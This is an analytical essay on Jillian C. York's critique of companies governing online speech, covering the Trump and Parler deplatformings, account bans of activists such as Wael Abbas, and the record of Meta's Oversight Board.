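# Jillian C. York on deplatforming, the Oversight Board and corporate control of online speech

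## Why does Jillian York object to companies governing speech?

Jillian C. York is an American writer and activist who directs international work on freedom of expression at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation. York first focused on censorship by states. After some years spent largely in Morocco, York joined Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society in 2008 and worked on the OpenNet Initiative, which tracked the websites that governments blocked. York moved to EFF in 2011. O'Donovan's interview with York for *Monday Q&A* (2013), a feature of Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab, was still mostly about governments, and covered sites that went offline just before an election and malware on activists' computers. But York had been collecting complaints about companies since at least 2010, and later wrote a book about the companies, *Silicon Values* (2021).

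Three terms recur in this debate. Content moderation is how a platform makes and enforces rules on what users may post, whether by deleting posts or by quieter measures such as ranking them so low that few people see them. Deplatforming means suspending or banning a person or group from a service, as Twitter and Facebook did with Donald Trump in January 2021. Private speech governance is the wider arrangement in which companies rather than states write the rules on speech, enforce them and judge the disputes. According to a podcast from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Facebook was removing some 23,339 posts and other items a minute in the third quarter of 2022, while the US Supreme Court has decided some 247 First Amendment cases in its entire history. Takedowns and Supreme Court rulings are very different kinds of decision, but when people lose a dispute over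 what they may say online, a company has now usually made the decision.

### What the law leaves to the companies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not Facebook, but many Americans think otherwise. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a 2019 survey in which 65 percent agreed that social media companies violate users' First Amendment rights when they ban people over the content of their posts.

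In a September 2010 paper for the OpenNet Initiative, *Policing Content in the Quasi-Public Sphere*, York noted that the constitutional guarantee of free speech does not extend to privately owned space, online or off. Courts had made exceptions. In Marsh v. Alabama (1946), the Supreme Court held that the owners of a company town could not forbid religious leaflets in its business district, and in 1994 protesters won the right to hand out literature in New Jersey shopping malls. York cited these cases as analogies but judged a legal remedy against Facebook "highly unlikely". That forecast has held up. PragerU, a conservative video producer, later relied on Marsh in a suit against YouTube, and the appeals judge found the argument "not persuasive", according to Pixel Envy's *'Silicon Values'* (2022), a Canadian blogger's review of York's book.

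York also defends much of Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what users post and lets them remove posts without losing that shield. In the book, York calls the liability shield important because without it companies would have a reason to police everything in advance. York told the New Statesman that reforming the law would probably entrench the largest firms.

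York accepts that companies may moderate, but objects to who does it and by what right. The downside of the law, York writes in *Silicon Values*, is that "unelected leaders with no particular qualifications" set the rules and can change them at a whim. The book's first chapter describes social media platforms as a society with "no democratic participation, no transparency, and no due process". A political theorist would summarize York's position as a complaint that the companies lack democratic legitimacy, meaning a claim to rule that rests on the consent of the governed and on their power to remove those who rule.

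### The argument

York's argument, pieced together from the book, the interviews and the early papers, is roughly that a few firms control the places where people speak. Their executives write the rules without asking users, and commercial interests distort those rules. The mistakes mostly affect people who are far from Silicon Valley or already marginalized, and who have nowhere comparable to go. In York's view, executives therefore have no good claim to their power, even if the law allows it.

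York's objection depends largely on a platform's size. She is concerned about a handful of all-purpose platforms becoming "the agora for billions of people", the agora being the public square of an ancient Greek city. In 2020 Facebook alone had more than 1.7 billion daily users, about 300 million more than the population of China. She doesn't object to a Jewish dating site that turns Christians away, or to a knitting forum that won't host political debate.

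This partly answers the objection from editorial freedom. A commentary from the American Civil Liberties Union presents that objection as one of two incompatible frames. In that frame, Facebook is legally a publisher like the New York Times, free to print or refuse what it likes, so nobody who cares about free expression need worry about its decisions. Pixel Envy also thinks it right for owners to choose the range of permissible posts, but finds the size and scope of the big platforms worrying, which is close to York's position. York borrows a line from the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, that the law often lets intermediaries have "their free speech and everyone else's too". The argument lacks a clear threshold, because "large, all-purpose platforms" marks only roughly the point at which a company goes from editing speech to governing it.

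York has good evidence about how the rules came about. *Content Moderation is Broken* (2019), an EFF post that the website Techdirt republished under York's name, describes how Roz Bowden, who worked the night shift at MySpace from 2005 to 2008, had to decide more or less on the spot whether a tiny bikini counted as nudity. At Google, colleagues called the deputy general counsel Nicole Wong "The Decider". York contrasts this with Germany, which bans Holocaust denial and incitement to hatred. Germans may dislike those laws, but they can read them in a library and know the consequences of breaking them.

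The book's title refers to the beliefs of the people who make such decisions. Ethan Zuckerman, a friend and former co-author, asked York about it in the podcast episode *Jillian C. York Thinks Fighting Censorship Needs Platform Accountability*. York distinguished US values, which lean on the First Amendment, from international human rights, and both from the ideology of "a select few really privileged individuals" at the technology companies. One example was Facebook's insistence on real names. In November 2010 the company took down an Egyptian page that two months later would call people to join the uprising of 25 January. The page had not promoted violence, but its administrators had used pseudonyms, with good reason in a police state. As York recalls it, Mark Zuckerberg thought that having more than one identity showed a lack of integrity. The page came back only after well-connected people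 lobbied for it and a woman willing to use her own name stepped in.

Critics have told York that those administrators agreed to the rules when they signed up. She answers in the book that the founders led people to expect spaces for the free exchange of ideas, then tightened the restrictions as the sites grew. That reply is only half convincing. It shows that the companies disappointed people, but a user who stays after the rules change has arguably accepted the new ones. York's 2010 paper has better evidence. It reports that Facebook was then available in more than a hundred languages but published its terms of service in five. Many users therefore could not read what they were agreeing to, which weakens their consent, and it is weaker still if refusing means losing touch with everyone they know.

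York's view of whether users can leave has shifted. The 2010 paper conceded that leaving often works. Someone who loses a YouTube account can try Vimeo, and an unhappy Flickr user can move to Photobucket. Facebook was the exception because it holds the user's network. "You can't take it with you", York wrote that May in a blog post, also titled *Policing Content in the Quasi Public Sphere*, explaining why a planned Quit Facebook Day was attracting little support. Just over 11,000 of the site's more than 400 million users signed up to quit. York stayed too, unsure how else to reach a thousand contacts or support campaigns abroad. By the time of the conversation with Zuckerman, York had extended the point to YouTube, arguing that Syrians filming a war on their phones cannot be expected to build their own site and that the smaller video services moderate no better.

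York's claim is strong for individual users but weaker for the industry as a whole. The rival view is that the market disciplines the companies. A Cato Institute review of Tarleton Gillespie's book *Custodians of the Internet* takes up Gillespie's remark that moderation is, in many ways, the commodity that platforms sell, and that users may leave if they get too little or too much of it. Large numbers of users do move. Facebook had only recently overtaken MySpace in the United States when York wrote the 2010 paper, and TikTok has since broken into a market that looked closed. But this doesn't help a dissident who loses an account while their friends and audience stay on the platform.

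On profit, York argued in 2010 that platforms have to please users, make money and stay unblocked in as many countries as possible, and that the compromise sometimes harms users. YouTube, for example, hid videos critical of the Thai king from viewers in Thailand as part of a settlement that ended a block on the whole site. The same paper describes how Facebook deactivated the page of a satirical one-woman show called "I Heart Hamas", along with the personal account of its performer, Jennifer Jajeh. Jajeh had bought advertisements for the show, so she wrote to the advertising sales department, and within 24 hours a representative replied that the group was back. User support told her that her personal account was permanently gone and the decision was final, and reversed it only when she explained the show's title. In a passage that the New Statesman quotes, York writes that Facebook and its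 peers "operate more like churches than courts", open to influence from states and the wealthy.

These examples show companies protecting their access to markets and looking after customers. They do not show that the trade in personal data shapes the rules on speech, although the book's subtitle, *The Future of Free Speech Under Surveillance Capitalism*, suggests it does. That link is the least developed part of York's case. Karlin Lillington, reviewing the book for The Irish Times, found no significant exploration of it and called the title an odd choice.

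York also gives examples of who is harmed when companies govern speech. Early in the Syrian war, YouTube loosened its rules to keep footage of atrocities online. Then the Islamic State grew, governments pressed the companies to act against terrorism, and footage that might have served as evidence began to disappear, increasingly through automated removal. In Lebanon, where Hezbollah is both a political and an armed force, platforms that follow the US terrorism list have removed even discussion of it. According to the 2019 EFF post, rules against homophobic abuse have also caught gay users who had reclaimed words like "dyke". York described the export of American norms as "colonialism". Leo Hollis, York's editor at the publisher Verso, recalls in *Silicon Values: a Letter from the Editor* (2021) that the book began with the notion of "digital colonialism".

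In the 2010 paper York called these cases "anecdotes indicative of a broader problem", which is fair. Without counts of wrongful removals by country or group, nobody can say that the burden falls hardest on outsiders. The paper also includes a deleted post by Sarah Palin, a former US vice-presidential candidate. The cases are more convincing about what happens after a mistake. Facebook publicly apologised to Palin, but Kacem El Ghazzali, a Moroccan atheist blogger, did not get his profile back. Najat Kessler, a critic of Islam who lived in the United States, sent a scan of her driver's licence and had heard nothing a month later.

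York's own work gives reasons to doubt that elected governments would govern speech any better. In the 2013 interview, York said that no government had yet got internet blocking right, and mentioned an Australian blacklist that had included the websites of a dentist and a tailor. In the 2010 paper, York acknowledged that someone living under a repressive regime may be freer on a foreign company's platform than under the law at home. York accepts in the book that democratic governments have some right to limit expression, but nowhere treats state control as the obvious cure, and several of the worst removals in York's account began with pressure from a state. The argument, if it works, shows that executives lack a good claim to govern speech, but not who has a better one.

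### A change of mind

York once wanted companies to moderate very little. In a January 2017 interview about online censorship for Princeton SPIA's *Q&A* (2017), York said, "I don't see censorship as a solution to anything", and asked whether company rules on hate speech, which may clear a user's feed, do anything about the racism behind the posts. In the closing chapter of *Silicon Values*, York says of the belief that platforms should leave speech alone, with very few exceptions, "That was naïve." York adds, in a line quoted in Lillington's review, "Were it not for the platforms, I would still hold these views". York's view changed because hateful speech that people could once answer in the open now reaches millions of screens in seconds, which makes the problem one of "freedom of reach".

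York's new position is that Silicon Valley still should not be the arbiter of speech, but that since "we have entrusted these corporations" with the job, they must do it responsibly. Pixel Envy objects to the word "entrusted", given how often users complain about moderators' decisions. The word is also a problem for York, because it implies that the public in some sense consented to companies having this power, and the rest of the book depends on the public not having consented. It would be more careful to say that the companies have the power and are unlikely to give it up soon. The break with the past is also less sharp than "naïve" suggests, because York was already asking companies in 2010 for open procedures and proper ways of settling disputes with users, which presupposes that they will keep moderating.

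Lillington regretted that York held back this change of view until the end. Earlier chapters sometimes seem to reject limits on speech while also deploring the hatred that platforms leave up, which may confuse readers who don't yet know York's current position. Lillington admired the first-hand material from York's years of dealing with activists and with some of the well-meaning people who worked at the companies early on. Reviewers disagreed about whether the book offers solutions. Pixel Envy called it "not a book about solutions". Vanessa Baird of the New Internationalist, in an extract on York's web page for *Silicon Values*, found the proposals "clear and democratic", and singled out independent content moderation and a user-led movement.

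## What did York say about the Trump suspensions and other account bans?

*Silicon Values* had not yet come out when supporters of President Donald Trump, who had lost the November election, stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That night Twitter locked Trump's account until 12 hours after he deleted tweets that broke its rules, and threatened a permanent ban if he broke them again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Donald Trump*. The next day Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook would keep Trump out at least until his term ended on 20 January. On 8 January Twitter banned Trump permanently, cutting him off from 89 million followers, as Freking (2021) reported in *Can social media companies boot Trump?* Twitter cited "the risk of further incitement of violence". *Platforms' Looming Trump Decision* (2022), a memo by the campaign group Accountable Tech, records that Twitter thought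 two of Trump's latest tweets were highly likely to inspire people to copy the attack. Within a week Snapchat had banned Trump permanently and YouTube had suspended him indefinitely.

York responded within days. The main statement of York's view is an essay that MIT Technology Review published as "Users, not tech executives, should decide what constitutes free speech online" and Verso reposted on 12 January as *Who Should Decide?* (York, 2021). *Everything pundits are getting wrong about this current moment in content moderation* (York, 2021), a list on York's own blog dated 10 January, is blunter.

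### Who had lost accounts before Trump

Republicans had called the suspension a violation of Trump's free speech. York replies in her essay that the First Amendment protects both Trump's right to speak and the companies' right to remove what he says. The author Vivek Ramaswamy and the constitutional scholar Jed Rubenfeld argued in a newspaper article that the companies should count as state actors, because Congress had used inducements and threats to make them censor on its behalf. Columbia Journalism Review's *Platform ban of Trump and Parler raises questions about speech and power* (2021) summarizes their article. Trump made a similar argument in court, and a federal judge rejected it in May 2022.

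York also denies that the ban was unprecedented. Facebook had already banned Myanmar's top general and other military leaders after reports of genocide there. It also bans Hezbollah, which holds seats in Lebanon's parliament, and leaders of countries under US sanctions. In her blog post, York concedes only that no technology company had previously removed a sitting US president.

These cases are less alike than York's list suggests. The Myanmar bans are fairly close to Trump's, because Facebook judged that powerful men were using its service to foment hatred. Facebook removed Hezbollah and the sanctioned leaders because of how it read US law, and would presumably have done so however they behaved online. Their bans show that foreign politicians were losing accounts long before most American commentators took an interest, but they are weaker precedents for a company deciding for itself that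 an elected leader has become too dangerous to host.

The Indian example concerns content the companies left up. York writes that Trump was "far from the only world leader" using the platforms to foment unrest, and points to the BJP, the party of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The essay cites no particular BJP posts, so readers have to take the similarity on trust. Unequal treatment also doesn't settle what should have happened to Trump, since Facebook could have been consistent by banning Indian politicians or by leaving Trump alone. York doesn't choose between these, but grants that the ban had short-term benefits and says that "reasonable people can disagree" about whether it was right.

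The blog post also disputes the claim that January 2021 saw the biggest purge in the history of the internet. Twitter had just removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory. York's counterexample is Twitter's removal of more than a million alleged Islamic State accounts, "with zero transparency" and with almost no objection from the people now complaining. The comparison is a little unfair, because Twitter removed those accounts, about 1.2 million in total, over more than two years, and the QAnon accounts in a few days. But York's main complaint, that these critics overlooked earlier removals, still holds. In 2020 alone, York writes, companies anxious to comply with sanctions wrongly removed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people for using terms related to Iran. One was a Los Angeles craftworker who had listed "Persian dolls" on the marketplace Etsy.

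### Should politicians get more latitude?

For years Facebook and Twitter had protected elected officials' posts more than ordinary people's. York thinks this is backwards, because hateful speech has a greater impact when it comes from a public figure. According to Accountable Tech, a witness later told the congressional inquiry into the riot that Twitter would have suspended Trump "a very long time ago" if he had been any other user.

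Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight First Amendment Institute, started from nearly the opposite rule and took a firmer position on the ban. In *Knight Institute Comments on Suspension of President Trump's Social Media Accounts*, he said that platforms should have a "heavy bias" towards leaving leaders' speech up, because the public needs to hear it to hold them to account. He made an exception for incitement to violence, because replies can't counter the harm it does, nor can a later election undo it. He thought such incitement justified a suspension, at least if the leader persists.

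The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was more worried. Kate Ruane, one of its lawyers, said on 8 January that she understood the desire to ban Trump, but that everyone should be concerned about the companies' "unchecked power" over platforms that billions rely on, especially when "political realities make those decisions easier" (The Washington Times, 2021). Five months later, in *The Problem With Censoring Political Speech Online*, Eidelman and Ruane (2021) acknowledged that the ACLU disagreed with groups more willing to limit leaders' speech. They agreed that a politician's call for hatred or violence may be more persuasive than anyone else's, but thought the public interest in hearing it was also greater. For example, courts had considered Trump's tweets as evidence in challenges to his ban on transgender soldiers and his "Muslim ban". Eidelman and Ruane wanted the biggest platforms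 to avoid account-wide penalties and to preserve any political posts they removed.

That last proposal reduces the disagreement with York. Voters and judges can read an archived tweet even if it no longer reaches 89 million people, which means much of the value the ACLU sees in leaders' speech doesn't depend on a live account. York had also once been more sympathetic to the exemption. The 2019 EFF post under York's name said there was "some sense" in it, since people should know what their politicians are saying.

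Platforms could treat politicians and ordinary users equally by protecting ordinary users more or by protecting politicians less. EFF's statement on the suspensions favored the first approach, asking platforms to be as careful about removing an ordinary user's posts as they had been with heads of state. York's essay stresses the damage politicians do and could just as easily support the second. In June 2021 Facebook took the second approach, at least in its stated policy, when it said it would stop treating politicians differently in deciding whether a post was newsworthy enough to stay up despite breaking the rules. It also replaced Trump's open-ended suspension with a two-year one, after its Oversight Board had demanded a defined penalty.

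### What a ban did to Wael Abbas

York focuses more on who should decide than on whether suspending Trump was right. She finds "no reason to trust Zuckerberg" and other technology leaders with such questions, and cites Facebook's ban on breasts, its habit of suspending users who respond to hate speech, and its failure to remove calls for violence in Myanmar and India. The essay's original title gives the decision to users, but that is hard to apply to Trump. People can choose whom to follow, but muting the president would not have protected members of Congress from the mob.

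York's answer makes more sense for people like Wael Abbas, an Egyptian journalist who spent years documenting police abuse. As the New Statesman recounts, YouTube removed his account in 2007 after complaints about graphic footage of police violence. Around the same time, another of his videos helped convict two officers of torture. YouTube restored the account after well-known human rights activists pressed it to do so. In 2017, Twitter removed an account that held ten years of his work, and a similar campaign failed to get it back. Abbas compared the loss to "Hitler burning books". In 2018, Egyptian state security arrested him on charges that included spreading false news and misusing social networks.

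In *Silicon Values*, York writes that the Egyptian government "finally got its way" with the cooperation of two of the biggest platforms. "Cooperation" goes further than the evidence in the New Statesman's account. It reports that the bans coincided with the arrest and that a state newspaper welcomed them, but it mentions no request from the government. The companies may have applied their rules on graphic content without considering who was posting or why. The result was much the same for Abbas, who, unlike Trump, had no press office to fall back on. Trump later started his own social network, Truth Social.

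York told the magazine that deplatforming "affected the left long before it affected the right", contrary to warnings that the left would be next. York was thinking of human rights activists under authoritarian governments, Palestinians and sex workers, who often had no right of appeal. "Maybe Trump's tweets do constitute real harm," York said, and added that anyone pushing for censorship also has to think about whom it will hurt.

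### Parler and the companies underneath

Many of Trump's followers moved to Parler, a Twitter rival with looser rules. Google and Apple had dropped Parler from their app stores by 9 January, and Amazon Web Services stopped hosting it on 10 January. Quartz's *Amazon's Parler ban displays Big Tech's power over online speech* concluded that such companies sometimes have more power over online speech than the US government does. Six other hosting firms then reportedly turned Parler away, according to the Cato Institute's *Brief History Deep Deplatforming*.

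York writes in the blog post that infrastructure companies play a different role from sites built for users' posts and should not take such decisions lightly. But York again objects to the word "unprecedented". Amazon had dropped WikiLeaks in 2010, before anyone had charged the group with a crime. York blames concern from the State Department, while a news report quoted by Cato mentions questions from congressional staff. Apple had also threatened to expel the blogging site Tumblr over child sexual abuse images it was unknowingly hosting, and Tumblr responded with a near-total ban on nudity.

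EFF made the fuller argument that week. It describes the internet as a stack, with sites like Facebook at the top, internet service providers at the bottom, and web hosts, domain registrars and payment processors in between. A site at the top can delete one post, and its user can usually go elsewhere. A host often has no relationship with the person who wrote the post, and finds it cheaper to cut off a whole site than to investigate a complaint. The risks also add up, because a speaker has to satisfy every company in the stack, including some the speaker has never heard of. EFF expected future cases to resemble Parler less than Zoom's 2020 decision to block a university event featuring Leila Khaled, which Zoom justified by her alleged ties to a group that the US lists as terrorist. EFF advised infrastructure companies to refuse to be chokepoints.

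Others thought Parler had little to complain about. Techdirt's *A Few More Thoughts On The Total Deplatforming Of Parler* called the removals legal and reasonable, and said it would worry more if the government had pressured companies into them or if Parler had no other options. The Internet Governance Project's *The Parler Case Success Story of the Section 230 Regime* (2021) admitted initial shock at the speed of the removals, but soon decided that the charge of private censorship "looks overstated" and predicted that Parler would return.

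Parler came back with a new host in February and returned to Apple's store that spring. But Apple required stricter moderation of hate speech, which Parler applied to its iPhone app and not to its website. The optimists were right that Parler would survive, but a company further down the stack could still dictate what its users saw, as EFF had said. EFF's position has since become less absolute. It later wrote that a company such as Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, should not claim to be infrastructure when a site can stay online without it. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had dropped a neo-Nazi site and wrote that he lacked "the political legitimacy" to judge content, which is nearly York's argument.

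### Did the bans work?

In *Twitter and Facebook Just Proved That Deplatforming Works*, Elie Mystal (2021) argued that the bans had obviously worked. Extremists had threatened state capitols on Inauguration Day, but almost nobody came. One protester turned up in Albany and a handful in Sacramento. A man in Austin told a reporter that he had expected more people, but that Facebook had banned him and he didn't know whether anyone had planned anything. Mystal concedes that 25,000 troops probably did more than the bans to protect Washington. Even at the state capitols, extra security and fear of arrest could explain the low turnout as well as the bans.

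McCabe, Ferrari, Green and colleagues provide much better evidence in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, published in Nature in 2024. They tracked more than 500,000 active Twitter users as the company removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. Less misinformation circulated afterwards, both from the removed accounts and from people who had followed them, and many other spreaders of misinformation left Twitter voluntarily. But the researchers could not determine how much of the drop the bans caused, because the riot and its aftermath changed what people were posting in the same few days. The study also covers only Twitter, so it did not measure how much of the material moved elsewhere.

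Removing a whole site seems harder. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) studied the 2022 campaign by several technology firms to shut down Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organized harassment. The forum came back after weeks of outages, with about half its former activity. The paper argues that infrastructure firms do not violate free speech by dropping such a customer, but warns that once activists have made these firms act as moderators, policymakers will want to do the same.

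Evidence of this kind helps in judging whether a ban does enough good to justify its harms, but not whether the right person ordered it. Twitter's removal of Abbas was also effective, in that ten years of evidence about the Egyptian police disappeared from public view. If Mystal is right that deplatforming works, York's question about who controls it becomes more urgent.

### The accounts come back

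Mystal predicted that the companies would let the extremists return because it was profitable. Trump's accounts came back within about two years. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and restored Trump's account in November, after about 52 percent of voters in a poll on the site favored reinstatement. Users had a say, but Musk wrote the question and could have ignored the result. Meta had said that it would ask experts whether the risk to public safety had receded. Accountable Tech argued that the risk had grown, citing surging threats against election officials and Trump's continuing posts about a stolen election. Meta restored his accounts in early 2023, and YouTube followed in March.

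Trump had sued Twitter, Facebook and YouTube over the suspensions. His case looked weak, since he had lost against Twitter in the trial court and a majority of the Supreme Court had in 2024 described a platform's curation of its feed as protected expression. After he returned to the White House, all three companies settled. Meta agreed in January 2025 to pay $25 million, most of it for his presidential library. The UnPopulist's editors were already describing Zuckerberg that month, in *In the Age of Social Media*, as under pressure from the incoming administration. X, formerly Twitter, reportedly paid about $10 million in February, and YouTube agreed in September to pay $24.5 million, most of it towards a new White House ballroom.

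In the essay, York calls executives poor judges of speech, but these events are only moderate evidence for that. The settlements do not show that Twitter misread the two tweets in 2021, or that Facebook was wrong about the danger. The events fit better with York's other criticism, that the companies give in to states and the wealthy. Facebook and Twitter indulged Trump while he was in power and banned him when he had two weeks left in office and his opponents were about to control the White House and both houses of Congress. Two of the three companies that later paid him had the same owners as when they suspended him. The pattern isn't perfect, since Twitter restored Trump's account because it had a new owner, and Meta restored his accounts at the end of a suspension whose length it had set in advance.

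York can use either fault to argue that executives should not have the job, but the two need different remedies. Better rules and better-informed staff might have helped Facebook in Myanmar, but would have been little use to Meta in January 2025, when the president of the United States was the plaintiff in a lawsuit against it.

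## Why did York doubt Facebook's Oversight Board, and what has its record shown?

In 2018, before it suspended Trump, Facebook responded to people who thought executives should not have the last word on speech by announcing a kind of "supreme court" for difficult moderation decisions. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that the charter Facebook completed in September 2019 allowed this Oversight Board to overrule Mark Zuckerberg. Before the launch, York doubted that the Board would have enough power over the company. Six months after the Board's first decisions, York thought it was giving Facebook good advice but Facebook was doing too little with it.

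### How the Board works

People who disagree with a decision about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads must exhaust Meta's own appeals process before they can appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, favoring those that affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. According to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), members then examine whether Meta's decision fitted its policies, values and human rights commitments.

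Meta has agreed to carry out the Board's binding ruling on the post itself, unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also make recommendations about the underlying rule or its enforcement. These could help millions of other users, but Meta can reject them and has promised only to respond within 60 days.

Meta funds the Board through a trust. Lawfare reported that the company had irrevocably transferred $280 million to the trust, and that the Board had never filled the 40 seats it first advertised. The Board had 21 members when it published its five-year report in December 2025. Under the charter, Facebook chose the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other founding members. A committee of the Board now selects candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them.

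People who disagree about the Board are often judging different things. Some care most about who chose its members, others about whether it reasons fairly, and others about whether it changes Meta's behavior.

### Who chooses the members

EFF raised its objections in May 2020, when Facebook announced the Board's first members. It expected the Board to hear too few disputes to make much difference. A quarter of the members were American, and others lived or worked in the United States, although moderation errors most harm vulnerable communities, many of them in other countries. EFF saw too few members from the Middle East, North Africa and Southeast Asia, and no advocates for LGBTQ or disabled people. It also thought the members had little experience of content moderation, and feared they would depend on Facebook to explain it.

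EFF thought the Board seemed designed for "parochial U.S. concerns", such as complaints from conservatives. The Board's record gives little support to that worry. Its most famous case was about Trump, but the Board has restored Iranian protest slogans, news reports about the Taliban and posts about a Kurdish prisoner in solitary confinement.

The worry about the small number of cases has held up better. Social Media Today reported almost 400,000 appeals and 53 decisions in 2023, about one decision for every 7,500 appeals. In *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* (Platformer, 2025), Casey Newton counted a little over 200 published decisions in five years, some of which took most of a year. But as Social Media Today points out, one policy change can settle thousands of similar disputes. The small number of cases is therefore a serious fault mainly if Meta ignores the board's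 recommendations.

EFF's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that Facebook had copied a court but left out the checks on appointing judges. In a democracy, voters may elect and dismiss judges, or one branch of government may appoint them and another confirm them. Jesse Lehrich of Accountable Tech was harsher a year later. *Civil rights and watchdog groups react to Facebook Oversight Board decision* (Hendrix, 2021) includes his statement that Facebook had financed the Board, written its charter, selected its trustees and members, and kept its algorithms and ad targeting out of the Board's reach. He called a company's private supreme court "an absurd embodiment" of its power.

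The legal scholars Laurence Helfer and Molly Land argued in 2023 that international human rights tribunals are a better comparison for the Board than domestic courts. Those tribunals also judge the states that set them up and rely on those states to comply. This weakens EFF's objection but doesn't remove it, because dozens of governments share the European Court of Human Rights, and no single one chooses all its judges or provides all its funding. Meta alone founded and funds the Board, and is the only company it judges.

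The Board lacks democratic legitimacy because users can neither choose nor dismiss its members. York's fullest published assessment of the Board discusses this only briefly. It calls for new members who better represent Facebook's users around the world, but mostly judges the Board on its advice and on what Facebook did with that advice.

### York and Kayyali's assessment

York and Dia Kayyali, a technology and human rights consultant, assessed the Board in July 2021, after it had decided 13 cases. In *The Facebook Oversight Board is making good decisions*, York and Kayyali (2021) were happy to find its recommendations "by and large congruent with our own". Nearly all of the 18 recommendations they considered echoed a call for clearer rules in the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil society standards. Nicolas Suzor, who helped write those principles, was on the Board by then.

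York and Kayyali describe the 18 recommendations as the Board's total to date, which is too low, because the Trump ruling alone, two months earlier, contained at least that many. They were presumably counting those in Facebook's first quarterly update, so their verdict rests on a small, early sample.

York and Kayyali largely agreed with the Board's defenders about the fairness of its reasoning. Kate Klonick, a law professor who had watched Facebook build the Board, argued in 2020 that it could help establish a user's right to fair procedure in moderation. In line with that argument, the Board's early recommendations were that Facebook explain which rule a user had broken, be open about automation and let a human hear appeals. York and Kayyali added that many people whose posts disappear "could never obtain justice" through a court. For them, a flawed board may be the only outside body that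 will hear their complaint.

Their main complaint was about Facebook's response. In case 2020-004-IG-UA, Instagram had removed a post about breast cancer awareness under its nudity rules. The Board asked Facebook to get better at recognizing images with text over them, so it would stop flagging posts about symptoms. It also asked Facebook to let users appeal to a human when an automated system removed a post for nudity.

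Facebook said that it had fully implemented the request for human appeals, but added in the same update that a human would review them "except in cases where we have capacity constraints related to COVID-19". York and Kayyali objected that the exception had been the norm "since March 2019". That date must be wrong, since COVID-19 was unknown until the end of that year, and they probably meant March 2020. Even so, if Facebook had been suspending human review for more than a year, it had not fully implemented a right to it. Facebook also defended automation as a useful way to check earlier decisions, but York and Kayyali replied that automated appeals are a poor substitute for review by a person.

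Facebook later did more about the original error. According to the Oversight Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the company built a new classifier, a program that recognizes posts about health. Over 28 days in 2023, it sent an extra 1,000 breast cancer posts to human reviewers instead of removing them, a small number for Instagram but a real improvement. Appeals still have problems, and the Board has since asked Meta to stop reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions. Meta replied in January 2026 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and its table of responses still listed the request as under assessment in August.

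### The secret list

York and Kayyali expected Facebook to resist most on its Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, which restricts what users may say about groups and people on an internal list. They wrote that leaks showed Facebook followed the US State Department's list of terrorist organizations uncritically. Automated searches for extremist content had also removed satire, art and posts arguing against extremists. The Board asked Facebook to publish its internal list, or at least to give examples.

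Facebook refused the request, which the Oversight Board recorded as "declined after feasibility assessment". The Sun Journal reported in 2024 that Meta feared for its employees' safety, but had eventually agreed to give the Board periodic updates on the list. So the Board can learn who is on it, but users still can't look it up the way Germans can look up their speech laws.

The Board later had more success with another part of the policy. Meta disclosed that the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", accounted for more removals than any other word. The company had treated it as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone on the list. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to stop automatically treating the word this way, and Meta adopted most of its advice. The Board then found that the daily number of posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times had risen by 19.5 percent,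 though conflict in the region could also have changed how often people used it. Still, York and Kayyali were too pessimistic if they thought Facebook would not loosen this part of the policy at all.

### The Trump ruling

In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Trump but rejected the open-ended penalty, which did not exist in Facebook's rules. The Board called it an "indeterminate and standardless penalty", a phrase that Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, quoted in the company's reply (Clegg, in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*). Facebook had six months to review the case and choose a penalty it could justify, and it set the suspension at two years.

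Many campaigners saw this as a dodge. A group of critics calling itself the Real Facebook Oversight Board said the experiment had failed. EFF was more favorable. In a statement that York did not sign, its legal director, Corynne McSherry, and its civil liberties director, David Greene, called the ruling "a careful and needed indictment" of Facebook's opaque and inconsistent moderation.

The Board had good reason to send the case back, since choosing the penalty itself would have meant inventing a rule for Facebook and applying it to Trump in the same ruling. But as a result, executives still decided how long to silence a former president. The ruling did have one lasting effect on policy, a protocol for moderating during crises that Meta created at the Board's request and introduced in August 2022.

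### What counts as implemented?

Facebook's early response looked fairly cooperative. In February 2021, *Facebook's Response to the Oversight Board's First Set of Recommendations* (Clegg, 2021) promised action on 11 of the first 17 recommendations. According to the five-year report, Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. Meta had answered 326 by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board's home page gives lower figures, more than 250 recommendations with 60 percent implemented or in progress, but it may be out of date.

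The five-year report does not break down the 75 percent figure. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists seven grades that separate full from partial implementation, and published proof from cases where Meta only says it has acted. Without a breakdown by grade, readers can't tell how much of the 75 percent is partial or how much rests on Meta's word.

Meta can be generous in judging whether it has carried out the Board's recommendations. In the Trump case, the Board asked for figures on restricted accounts, pages and profiles, with reasons, by region and country. Meta marked this recommendation "complete", though only implemented in part, because it publishes such data for European Union countries under EU law. That data doesn't cover users elsewhere, such as in Egypt or India.

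Another example concerns CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. The Board wanted former CrowdTangle users to get access to Meta's replacement within three weeks of applying, and asked for a full list of those users and their waiting times as proof. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, but described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75 percent of researchers thought the new tool let them continue their work. Meta reported "continuous engagements" with users and a public log of changes, but no survey results, and marked that recommendation complete too.

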